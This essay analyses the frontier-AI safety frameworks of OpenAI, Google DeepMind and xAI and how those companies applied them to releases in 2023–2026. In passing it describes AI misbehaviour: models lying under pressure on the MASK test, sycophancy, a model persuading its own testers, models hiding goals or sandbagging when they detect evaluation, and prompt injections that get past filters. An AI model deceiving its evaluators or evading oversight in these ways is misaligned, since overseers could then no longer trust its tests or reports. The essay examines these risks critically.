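In 2023, OpenAI rated a model Medium for persuasion if it could match typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper. A High model would be as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", a term OpenAI did not define. A Critical model could persuade almost anyone "to take action on a belief that goes against their natural interest". OpenAI wrote that such a model would be "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states".

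Under version 2, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria, which OpenAI based partly on a framework from Meta. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks do not fit these criteria and pointed to its definition of severe harm, but it did not go through the criteria one by one. The last column of this table applies the criteria to the old Critical level.

| Criterion | What it requires | Critical persuasion, as OpenAI defined it in 2023 |
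|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable path from the capability to severe harm | Met, if OpenAI was right about controlling nation-states |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Doubtful: researchers can measure changes of opinion, but can hardly ask a model to talk people into ruining themselves |
| Severe | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Probably met, for example if a model talked officials into a war; a manipulated election would not count by itself |
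| Net new | An outcome that existing tools, such as those of 2021, could not produce at that scale or cost, or in those hands | Met, since no existing propaganda works on almost everyone |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel immediately, or that nobody can feasibly put right | Disputed |

The last criterion is the only technical ground thezvi could find for the exclusion. A disinformation campaign takes time, and a company that spots one can close the accounts behind it, so the harm is neither instantaneous nor beyond remedy. thezvi thinks this reasoning is sound for ordinary persuasion but fails at the Critical level, because the model could persuade the people who would have to stop it. It might also convince its testers that it was not Critical.

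OpenAI's other reasons also fit the lower levels best. It said that it forbids the use of its products to manipulate political views, watches for influence operations, and supports technical standards and state laws on labelling the origin of content. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying. These measures are sensible responses to fake news articles and automated canvassing, but they would do little against a model that could persuade almost anyone to believe or do almost anything.

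An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn thought it reasonable to remove persuasion from the framework and handle it through the terms of service, because the risk is less clearly defined than that of a weapons attack and difficult to test for before release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also supports dropping the category, arguing that manipulation and deception by a model are more worrying than its ability to change people's political views. Oren Etzioni, the former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, called the decision a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive.

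The five criteria cannot explain why OpenAI removed persuasion altogether. OpenAI created research categories for capabilities that don't meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm, and it moved nuclear weapons and self-replication there. It could have moved Critical persuasion there too, with little added burden. By leaving it out, OpenAI also gave up its only promise to look for Critical persuasion before releasing a model.

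Evidence of AI's persuasiveness has since grown. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) found that one openly persuasive conversation moved opinion on an economic policy by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of covert argument moved it by only 1. Beating professionals is well above the old medium level, but far short of making almost anyone act against their own interests.

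OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European requirements. The framework lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyber offence, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI has set three capability tiers for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, and it calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory". It still believes that monitoring after release may be better than testing beforehand. Google DeepMind does have a capability threshold for manipulation.

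### Lower safeguards if a rival has weaker ones

Version 2 also has a new clause on marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what already exists. The clause lets OpenAI relax its requirements if, for example, another company publishes the weights of a model that is High in biology, with no working safeguards. An attacker could download that model, so strict controls on OpenAI's equivalent would prevent less harm than before, while still hindering legitimate biologists.

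Before lowering its requirements in that capability area, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the other system exists and lacks comparable safeguards. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and share information showing that its safeguards are still more protective than the other developer's.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, responded that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". The AI critic Gary Marcus told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI was signalling that none of its safety promises were fixed. OpenAI had anticipated Tegmark's objection in the clause itself, where it says it would stay more protective than the other developer to avoid a race to the bottom.

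That condition limits a race to weaker safeguards but doesn't prevent one. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 on an agreed scale and a careless rival's rate 2. OpenAI could drop to 3 and still be more protective than the rival. A third company with the same clause could do the same, so the least careful developer would set the level for everyone. Only the requirement that overall risk must not meaningfully rise would stop this, and OpenAI judges its own compliance. OpenAI would also have to decide how similar the two models are. If the rival's model just reaches High while OpenAI's is far above it, the rival's weak safeguards would do little to justify OpenAI lowering its own.

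More sympathetic critics focused on OpenAI's duty to admit publicly what it was doing. thezvi liked this duty, but wanted OpenAI to name the other company and have a trusted third party compare the safeguards. Otherwise, two developers could each call the other reckless. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the clause good but doubts that OpenAI would stay more protective. It argues that a company is more likely to admit to weaker safeguards if it has an honest way to do so.

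OpenAI does not appear to have announced any use of the clause, and it required stronger safeguards for Astra. But competitors' behaviour can affect a release even without the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the "baseline risk from other deployments", including how well other companies protect models that have crossed the same thresholds. OpenAI has not committed to acknowledging this step publicly. A competitor's weak safeguards could therefore lead the group to accept weaker safeguards from OpenAI, and the public might never find out.

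### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card within about a day of version 2 of the framework. It said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* reports that when CyberScoop asked for clarification, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the framework's rule on which releases it covers, and to a 2023 blog post in which OpenAI said it would prioritise testing for models more powerful than the current *industry* frontier.

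Version 2 covers releases with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, including every frontier model meant for use outside the company. It also covers significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if the change means the existing reports no longer reasonably apply. OpenAI says it will ordinarily take no extra safety measures for a model it has fine-tuned from one already judged below High.

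Version 2 may not have applied to GPT-4.1. The spokesperson cited it, but OpenAI wrote in the system card for the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini that theirs was the first release under version 2. So either GPT-4.1 came out under the 2023 version, or OpenAI did not count it as a release under the framework. The 2023 version required testing after any non-trivial gain in capability, but did not expressly require a public report on each model.

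OpenAI has a reasonable case on the narrow question of severe harm. The advisory group found that o3, the company's leading reasoning model at the time, was below High in all three tracked categories. GPT-4.1, a model built mainly for developers, was unlikely to have crossed a threshold that o3 had not.

The word "frontier" is harder to defend, because version 2 gives examples of frontier models but doesn't define the term. When OpenAI released version 2, it promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release", as it had for GPT-4o and others. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* reports that GPT-4.1 scored 21.4 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering. More capable models had come out since GPT-4o, so GPT-4.1 could beat it without being a frontier model. But if OpenAI measures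 against the whole industry, a model could lose its frontier status because a competitor released a better one.

Customers had other reasons to want a report. SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, set up GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o as financial-advice chatbots with the same instructions and ran more than 1,000 simulated cases. GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow intentional misuse. Dominik Jurinčić, one of the researchers, told CyberScoop that his team took four to five hours to write instructions that worked better, and that many businesses would reuse their old ones. These failures are far below the level of severe harm, so they don't show that the framework covered GPT-4.1. But customers lose information about such failures if a company decides that a model outside the framework doesn't need a system card.

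Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, said that OpenAI and other companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful models. The coverage rule is circular for outsiders. When a company decides that a model has no plausible chance of reaching a threshold, it is making a kind of threshold determination without publishing a report, and outsiders would need the evidence in that report to check the decision.

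### The Pro versions

Some of OpenAI's models come in a slower, more expensive Pro version. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes GPT-5 Pro as the ordinary thinking model with a setting for "parallel test time compute". In effect, the model works on a question several times at once, and the system uses the attempts to produce a better answer.

A model that is safely below a threshold with one attempt at each problem may not be with eight. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a hard problem on each attempt. If it makes eight independent attempts and the system can always recognise a correct one, the chance of success is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. Real gains are smaller, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes and the system sometimes picks the wrong answer.

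OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, with a system card for Thinking only. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Mahajan and a co-author (2026) argued that Pro was probably the best model in the world for many tasks that matter to catastrophic risk, and said they could find no public safety evaluation of it. While testing another model, they had accidentally spent $6,000 running biology research tasks on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking, and noticed that Pro did considerably better. They looked for official results to compare with theirs and found none. The introduction to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) names the Instant and Thinking versions of GPT-5.2 but not Pro.

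Mahajan and the co-author thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because of the filters OpenAI runs on its models. They worried about precedent and about researchers underestimating what the best systems could do. They estimated that GPT-5.2 Pro had led on sensitive biology tasks for about two months, until Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6.

They soon corrected the post. Commenters pointed out that the practice went back at least to o3-pro in 2025, and that OpenAI had explained it. For o3-pro, the company said the underlying model was the same as o3, so the o3 card applied. For GPT-5 Pro, it wrote that results from the thinking model were "strong proxies", so it had not rerun most of its safety evaluations. It did rerun the biology evaluations, because GPT-5 was near the High threshold in that area and parallel attempts could raise its score.

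The exception is a good rule in itself. If OpenAI has already judged a model to be High in biology and protected it accordingly, a somewhat stronger version needs no new safeguards until it approaches Critical. But if the ordinary version is just below High, the extra attempts could take Pro over the threshold. OpenAI therefore needs to test Pro separately only in the categories where the ordinary model is close to the next threshold. Mahajan and the co-author replied that nobody outside the company could tell whether GPT-5.4 Pro should have had the same treatment, or whether OpenAI had tested it privately.

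Version 2 of OpenAI's testing rules also calls for tests at the "highest-capability tier of system settings". If the company sells a Pro setting, that setting looks very much like the highest tier. On this reading, OpenAI should have used parallel attempts when it tested the thinking model, and whether Pro needs its own card is secondary. OpenAI could answer that it only promised to approximate an attacker's best effort, and that its other test conditions come close enough. Outsiders would need results for both the thinking model and Pro to check that.

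When o3-pro came out, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argued that the point of a *system* card is that the model isn't all that matters, and that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because the results would be much the same, it should say so. OpenAI gave this kind of explanation in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published seven weeks after GPT-5.4. It said it generally treats GPT-5.5's results as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, and tests Pro separately where it judges that the setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed.

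## Google DeepMind, 2024 to 2026: early warnings, revised thresholds and a late report

Google DeepMind's framework includes a warning stage meant to detect when a model is approaching a threshold, before any model crosses it. The company has revised its thresholds three times since May 2024. In spring 2025, between the first and second revisions, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public three weeks before publishing a safety report on it. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, wrote that week that the model was by many accounts the best in the world.

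### Critical levels and the alerts below them

Google sets a Critical Capability Level by identifying the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then determining the minimum abilities the model would need. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) contains five of these levels. Three cover misuse: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, help with cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The other two cover models that speed up or fully automate AI research.

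Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level. If a model crosses it, Google thinks a model could reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The alert can be based on test results, expert opinion or other information.

How early an alert has to come depends on how often Google tests. In version 1.0, Google aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Version 3.1 has no fixed interval. Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first release outside the company, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. It fully assesses an updated model again only if the model has meaningful new abilities or performance gains that Google believes could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

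### The cyber alert on Gemini 3.1 Pro

According to Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ConductAtlas quotes, the model was better at cyber tasks than its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro. Both had reached the cyber alert threshold. Google judged that 3.1 Pro was still below the critical level and kept its existing protections in place.

Under the framework, Google responds to an alert by looking more closely at how near the model is to the critical level and what risk it poses, with internal and external experts "as needed". Google then draws up a response plan, which will usually involve stronger safeguards. But if Google finds the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level, the plan may include moving the alert threshold.

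Suppose Google sets an alert at 60 points on a test because it expects the critical level to be at about 80. A model scores 66, and experts find that it fails at everything an attacker would find difficult. Google could reasonably conclude that the test was too easy and raise the alert to 70. The next model scores 69 and sets off no alert. The framework does not require Google to publish either alert level or the reason for the change.

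The framework also does not specify who closes an alert. An "appropriate governance function" must accept the remaining risk before Google releases a model that has reached a critical level. If a model has only set off an alert and Google decides that it has not reached the level, the risk automatically counts as acceptable. That decision therefore has the least procedure attached, although it matters most to outsiders.

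In its June 2025 technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models, Google wrote that 2.5 Pro had already passed the cyber alert threshold, and that a revision within a few months might reach the critical level. Two stronger models later, Google still had not reported that any model had reached that level. This is not a failing, since an alert that comes too early is better than one that comes too late. But it is hard to learn much from comparing the forecast with the later results, because Google rewrote the cyber threshold in between.

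### Four versions of the thresholds

| Version | Added | Removed or reworded |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 17 May 2024 | Autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research | |
| 2.0, 4 February 2025 | Deceptive alignment: a model deliberately undermining human control | Autonomy no longer a separate area; biosecurity widened to CBRN |
| 3.0, 22 September 2025 | Harmful manipulation | Cyber threshold reworded; deceptive alignment replaced by a broader, exploratory approach to misalignment |
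| 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Two "tracked" levels, below the critical ones | Misalignment merged with machine-learning research |

The rewording may matter more than the additions. In version 2.0, a model reached the critical level for cyber uplift if it cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. A model now has to provide "sufficient uplift" to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The research threshold originally gave a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress as an example, but now refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

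There is a case for the new wording, since people care about harm, and a tenfold cost reduction might add little harm if the attack was already cheap. But an outside researcher could at least try to estimate a cost reduction, whereas estimating "additional expected harm at severe scale" would require knowing Google's attack scenarios, how many people it thinks would attempt them, and what it counts as severe.

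Like OpenAI's fivefold indicator, the research threshold is triggered late, because a model reaches it only when it "has been used" to speed up AI development and progress has accelerated.

Version 3.1 has two tracked levels for "significant" harm that falls short of severe. One covers CBRN attacks on that smaller scale. The other, for stealth and situational awareness, covers a model that can work out the details of its own deployment and get round basic oversight. A model reaches this second level if Google "cannot rule out" that, without further safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control. Google's other thresholds do not count as reached just because the risk cannot be ruled out, though Anthropic's version 2.2 used that standard throughout. After a model reaches the second level, Google promises to assess the remaining risk periodically, including from high-risk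 uses inside the company.

The GovAI staff member's review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the tracked levels as an improvement and notes that version 3.1 was the only edition Google published without a press release. Google instead added an "updated" date to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), its announcement of the previous version. *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026) found that version 3.1 was still the newest edition five months later.

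### Manipulation as a critical level

Google added a threshold for manipulation five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts over the course of its interactions with people, to the point of severe harm. The definition concerns effects on the person talking to the model, so a model that only writes convincing propaganda for someone else to post would not obviously meet it.

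Google calls the level exploratory and warns that it may change substantially. Google DeepMind (2026) describes how it tries to measure the ability. Researchers record participants' attitudes, then randomly assign them to a group without AI or to one of two groups that talk to a model. The researchers steer the model explicitly in one of these two groups and less directly in the other. Afterwards they measure attitudes again and test whether behaviour has changed. They look at how often the model tries to manipulate people and how well it succeeds.

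Such experiments cannot directly show whether a model has reached the threshold, just as they could not for OpenAI's old Critical level for persuasion. The threshold still gives Google a reason to run them before a release.

### What Google promises and what it recommends to everyone

Google makes its firmest promises about safeguards against misuse by customers. If a model reaches a critical level for misuse, Google promises to develop safeguards, test them and write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. It will release the model outside the company only after the governance function agrees. Further development and internal use can continue without these safeguards.

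Google mostly treats protection against theft as a recommendation for the whole industry. It uses security levels from RAND, a US research organisation, with higher levels meant to stop stronger attackers.

| Critical level | Recommended security |
|---|---|
| CBRN, cyberattacks, manipulation | Level 2+: RAND's level 2, with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers other than states |
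| Accelerating AI research | Level 3 |
| Automating AI research | Level 4 |

Version 3.1 raised the first row to 2+. The extra measures may include background checks, teams that look for insider threats and round-the-clock incident response. Anthropic had relaxed its standard on insiders a year earlier, but that standard was a requirement, while Google's is a recommendation. Google may go ahead with a model at a critical level if the model's security meets the recommendation or if Google "otherwise" judges it adequate, for example because other developers protect similar models to the same degree. Google can also decide that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

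Google argues that these measures work only if the whole field adopts them. If five companies have equally dangerous models and four secure theirs, a thief will go to the fifth. That is true, but each of the five could use the same reasoning to justify waiting for the others. Google also understates what one careful company can do while it is ahead, because there is then no equivalent model to steal elsewhere.

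Like OpenAI, Google may accept weaker customer safeguards if similar models are already public with few protections. OpenAI has promised to acknowledge publicly when it does this, but Google has not.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental |
| 2 April | Google tells Fortune that it has tested the model and that a report is "forthcoming" |
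| 16 April | First model card, 22 days after release |
| 28 April | Expanded card with results of dangerous-capability tests |
| 17 June | General availability and the full technical report |
| 29 August | Open letter from British parliamentarians |

Tulsee Doshi, who led product for Gemini, told TechCrunch in early April that Google considered the release experimental, had already tested the model for safety, and would publish a model card when it made the model generally available. Google published the card two months before general availability.

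In the first version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google gave little information but promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences, including one coming soon". Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted an AI governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome". Twelve days after posting the card, Google added the dangerous capability results to it. By 9 May, it had removed the promise of regular reports from the card's introduction.

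Four months after Google published the fuller card, 60 members of the UK parliament accused it of breaking its international pledges, in a letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They wrote that the release "sets a dangerous precedent", TIME reported. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63 parliamentarians. One signatory, the former defence secretary Lord Browne, warned of a dangerous race if companies like Google treated such commitments as optional. According to MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025), the signatories wanted Google to clarify what it counted as deployment, explain how it worked with government testers and set a timetable for safety reports.

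Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments, including those from Seoul (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). It told TIME that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model but had received access only after the release.

### Was the release experimental?

Within days, Google had opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to everyone who used its free app, so hundreds of millions of people could use it. This matters because the danger from a model depends on who can use it and for what. Google's label would be plausible for a test with a limited group, where the company learns from users before a full launch.

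The commitment Google had signed also doesn't mention the label. At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish reports on all significant public releases of models more powerful than the existing state of the art. According to Fortune (2025), 2.5 Pro almost certainly qualified. Google advertised that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It also ranked first on Chatbot Arena, where users compare two anonymous answers, with a rating of 1437 to GPT-4o's 1406, according to *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5*. That 31-point lead is small and means that users would prefer 2.5 Pro's answer to GPT-4o's about 54% of the time.

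So the White House pledge covered the release, but it is less clear that Google broke it. Neither that pledge nor the Seoul promise to report publicly on a model's capabilities and limitations sets a deadline, so publishing after 22 or 34 days could still count as keeping both. Version 2.0 of Google's own framework did not promise a public report on each model, so the delay did not breach it.

Google's critics have a stronger argument about the pledge's purpose. A safety report is most useful when people are deciding whether to rely on a model, and without a deadline a company could meet the pledge after users have moved on to the next model. Google was also slow to explain outsiders' role, which the Seoul commitments cover. Its April model card mentioned external testers without naming them, and the public learned about the institute's role only in August.

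Under version 3.1, any release to people outside Google counts as an external deployment. The experimental version of 2.5 Pro would therefore need a full assessment before release, because it was released to hundreds of millions of users rather than a small group of trusted testers. Google still has not set a deadline for publishing assessment results.

### Gemini 4

Google handled its next generation of models more cautiously. Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced the model on 30 September 2026 as a tool for coding, office work and cyber defence. Google initially withheld it from the public, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported, and gave cyber defenders access first.

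The safety report followed in October. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) set out the company's approach on 13 October, about two weeks after the announcement. The delay was shorter than in 2025, and far fewer people had access in the meantime. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also differs in kind from the first 2.5 Pro card. It runs to more than 90 pages, assesses the model against both critical and tracked levels, and has sections on independent outside testing for each kind of misuse. For CBRN, Google also examined whether the model could tell it was being tested and deliberately did worse.

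Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, although Argon was automating some parts of the work. That finding puts Argon below the acceleration threshold as Google words it. Outsiders cannot easily check the finding against Google's internal rate of progress.

Shortly before, in early September, Google had moved a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into global affairs, closer to its lobbyists, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). The team's work includes assessing Gemini's chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and some staff feared that it would lose independence. Because Google does not name its governance function, outsiders cannot tell whether the move also changed who accepts the risk of a release.

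Four weeks after Argon, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced a stronger model and advertised its state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities. If Carbon came from a new foundational training run, it is a new model and the framework requires a full assessment before any general release. If it is a version of Argon, Google could hardly deny that it has meaningful new abilities, but would still have to decide whether those abilities undermined the reasons for accepting Argon's risk.

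## xAI, 2025 and 2026: a missed deadline and thresholds stated as numbers

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok models, published its framework three months later than planned. The August 2025 text contained two numeric limits that a model had to stay under for xAI to deploy it. Within a week, xAI released a model that exceeded one of them. In June 2026, it replaced both limits with an overall judgement.

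### The draft and its deadline

The framework xAI promised at Seoul was due in February 2025. That month xAI (2025) published an eight-page draft that would apply only to "future models not currently in development". The company planned to release an updated version within three months, by 10 May.

No update came, and the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, pointed this out within days. Dataconomy's *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline* (2025) covered the group's finding. According to *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, the group also objected that the draft did not explain how xAI would identify and carry out measures against the risks. xAI had listed some safeguards, such as filters, but only as things it might use.

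xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July, as Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) reported. Eight days later, Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, drew attention to the missing documentation. The release probably did not breach the draft. xAI later disclosed that it had begun training Grok 4 in about September 2024, so the model was already in development when the company wrote the draft. xAI's best model therefore came out under no framework at all.

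xAI (2025) published the final version on 20 August, 102 days after its own deadline. On the same day, in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), it described Grok 4's expert-level biology as the area of highest concern and reported that the model significantly exceeded human experts. xAI had added filters against help with biological and chemical weapons. But people had been using Grok 4 for six weeks, and *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post from the AI Lab Watch blog, says the model had no meaningful guardrails when it first came out.

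### Two limits

Under xAI's limit for misuse, Grok had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests on an internal biology and chemistry test, which xAI had developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Under its limit for loss of control, a model had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a public test of honesty under pressure.

MASK has 1,000 questions. The tester asks the model each one in a situation where lying would be useful, asks about the same fact in a neutral setting, and compares the answers. In one item, the model is a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model says yes to the tourist but answers the neutral question correctly, it has lied.

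The dishonesty rate is the share of all questions on which the model explicitly contradicts a belief it holds consistently. Evasive answers do not count as lies, so a model that lies 49% of the time is not necessarily honest the other 51%. Grok 2, an older model, lied on 63% of the questions, was honest on 14%, and evaded or gave some other response on the remaining 23%.

The February draft had suggested a different kind of limit, a maximum score on tests of dangerous knowledge and skills. xAI gave example figures but had not settled on final ones. Grok 4, tested without safeguards, exceeded all of the examples.

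| Test | Example limit in the draft | Human experts | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test: practical laboratory problems | 15% | 22.1% | 60% |
| BioLP-bench: finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | 20% | 38.4% | 47% |
| ProtocolQA: repairing failed protocols | 50% | 79% | 76% |
| WMDP-Bio: hazardous biology knowledge | 65% | 61% | 87% |
| WMDP-Cyber: hazardous cyber knowledge | 50% | Not given | 79% |
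| Cybench: hacking challenges | 30% | Not given | 43% |

Dropping these examples was defensible for biology. If xAI accepts that a model is dangerous without safeguards, it needs to know whether the safeguards work, and the limit on answering restricted requests is at least an attempt to measure that. For cyberattacks, xAI set no limit to replace the examples and relied instead on outside tests that had found Grok 4 weaker than a human professional. According to the AI Lab Watch post, xAI at first named the UK AI Security Institute as the tester, then removed the name a day or two later without changing the date on the card.

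### The MASK scores

| Model | Date of card | Dishonesty rate | Against the 50% limit | Test and settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | 43% | 7 points under | Original MASK, with an instruction to be honest |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | 71.9% | 21.9 points over | MASK, on a model for coding |
| Grok 4 Fast, reasoning | 19 September 2025 | 47% | 3 points under | Original MASK, apparently without the honesty instruction |
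| Grok 4 Fast, no reasoning | 19 September 2025 | 63% | 13 points over | Same |
| Grok 4.1, reasoning | 17 November 2025 | 49% | 1 point under | Original MASK, after training for honesty |
| Grok 4.1, no reasoning | 17 November 2025 | 46% | 4 points under | Same |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | 7 April 2026 | 27% | 23 points under | "Modified version" of MASK |
| Grok 4.5 | 14 July 2026 | 0.67% | No limit in force | Regraded MASK that ignores obvious role-play |
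| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.90% | No limit in force | Same |

Grok Code Fast 1 is the clearest case of a breach. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) describes it as a fast, efficient model for coding agents. The AI Lab Watch post reports the 71.9% score and quotes xAI's reasons for releasing the model anyway: it was less capable than Grok 4 in dangerous areas, and few people would use it as a general assistant. xAI did not directly acknowledge that the model was over the limit.

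Both reasons may be true, but the limit made no exception for weaker models or for coding. xAI's framework did allow that the benefits of a "particular modality and/or type of release" might outweigh the risk a test had identified. xAI could have invoked that clause and explained the benefits, but it argued instead that the score was not a serious concern for this model. That argument is odd for a test meant to guard against loss of control, because a coding agent can edit files and run commands, which a chatbot often can't do.

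Three weeks later, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reported a rate of 47% with reasoning, which was below the limit, and 63% without it, which was above. The framework did not specify whether every mode of a model had to pass. Adding a short instruction to answer truthfully lowered the rates to 21% with reasoning and 54% without it, but the second was still too high. xAI wrote in one place that it had put an honesty instruction into Grok 4 Fast's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and in another that the deployed prompt had none. It advised developers who needed a truthful model to turn reasoning on and add the instruction themselves.

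Grok 4.1 narrowly passed. With 1,000 questions and a rate near 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points, so a different set of similar questions could easily have put the reasoning version over the limit. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reported that Grok 4.1 lied more than Grok 4. With reasoning, it also went along with users' mistaken suggestions on 19% of questions, compared with 7% for Grok 4. xAI had named this sycophancy as another warning sign for loss of control but had set no limit for it.

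The improvement to 27% is harder to interpret because xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) does not explain how the company modified MASK. The card lists Grok 4 at 43% for comparison, the same rate as on the original test, so either the change made no difference to Grok 4's score or xAI compared scores from two different tests. xAI also gave no score for Grok 4.20's multi-agent mode, because MASK's instructions interfere with those that each agent receives. That is a good technical reason not to run the test, but it meant xAI offered a mode of Grok with no score against one of its two limits.

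### The limit on restricted requests

xAI reported less about its other limit. The Grok 4 card gave answer rates of about zero for harmful requests, but these came from a general set covering many kinds of crime. AI Lab Watch pointed out that xAI had not disclosed whether Grok 4 met the 1-in-20 limit. Even the general results were less complete than they looked. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the company admitted that its earlier cards had covered only the English prompts, although it had described a test in six languages.

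The same card came closest to showing whether a model met the limit. xAI's filter missed 3% of restricted biology requests and none of the chemistry requests, both within the limit of 1 in 20. When the requests included prompt injections, which are text written to manipulate the system, the filter missed 20% of the biology requests, four times the limit, and 12% of the chemistry requests. This does not prove a breach, because the model may still refuse a request that the filter misses. But the framework did not specify whether the limit applied to ordinary requests or to attacks, and the filter was good enough on its own only for ordinary requests.

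For Grok 4.20, xAI wrote only that the filter refused "almost all" direct requests. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) later reported refusal rates of 97.9% for biology and 96.7% for chemistry. Those imply failure rates of 2.1% and 3.3%, which would have met the old limit, though they come from a different internal test.

### Are numbers better than descriptions?

A numerical threshold leaves little room for argument about compliance. Anthropic and its critics disagreed over who counted as an insider, and nobody outside Google can say exactly when AI research has "substantially" accelerated. With Grok Code Fast 1, a reader only had to compare 71.9 with the limit of 50. MASK is public, so anyone can run it, although a fair check would need the same version and instructions. The limit on the restricted-request test was also precise, but outsiders can't repeat that test without xAI's help.

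xAI's security standard was a description, and it shows the difference. The company wrote that its protections were sufficient to stop a motivated attacker other than a state from stealing critical model information. AI Lab Watch found this implausible, partly because Musk said a week later that an engineer had taken xAI's entire code repository. xAI published no result that could settle the matter.

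AI Lab Watch's main objection to the MASK limit is that a model with secret goals might act honestly during tests so that people will trust and deploy it. A low MASK score cannot distinguish that model from a safe one. Most MASK lies also come from following instructions, as when the zoo's assistant promotes the zoo, and have little to do with a model pursuing its own aims. AI Lab Watch also argues that 50% would be far too high even if the test were relevant. These seem to me to be sound objections to using MASK as the only release limit for loss of control, though it is still useful to know whether a model lies readily on request.

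A reader of the post added that a model would surely recognise the zoo question as a test. xAI had conceded in its framework that models may change their behaviour if they can tell they are being tested.

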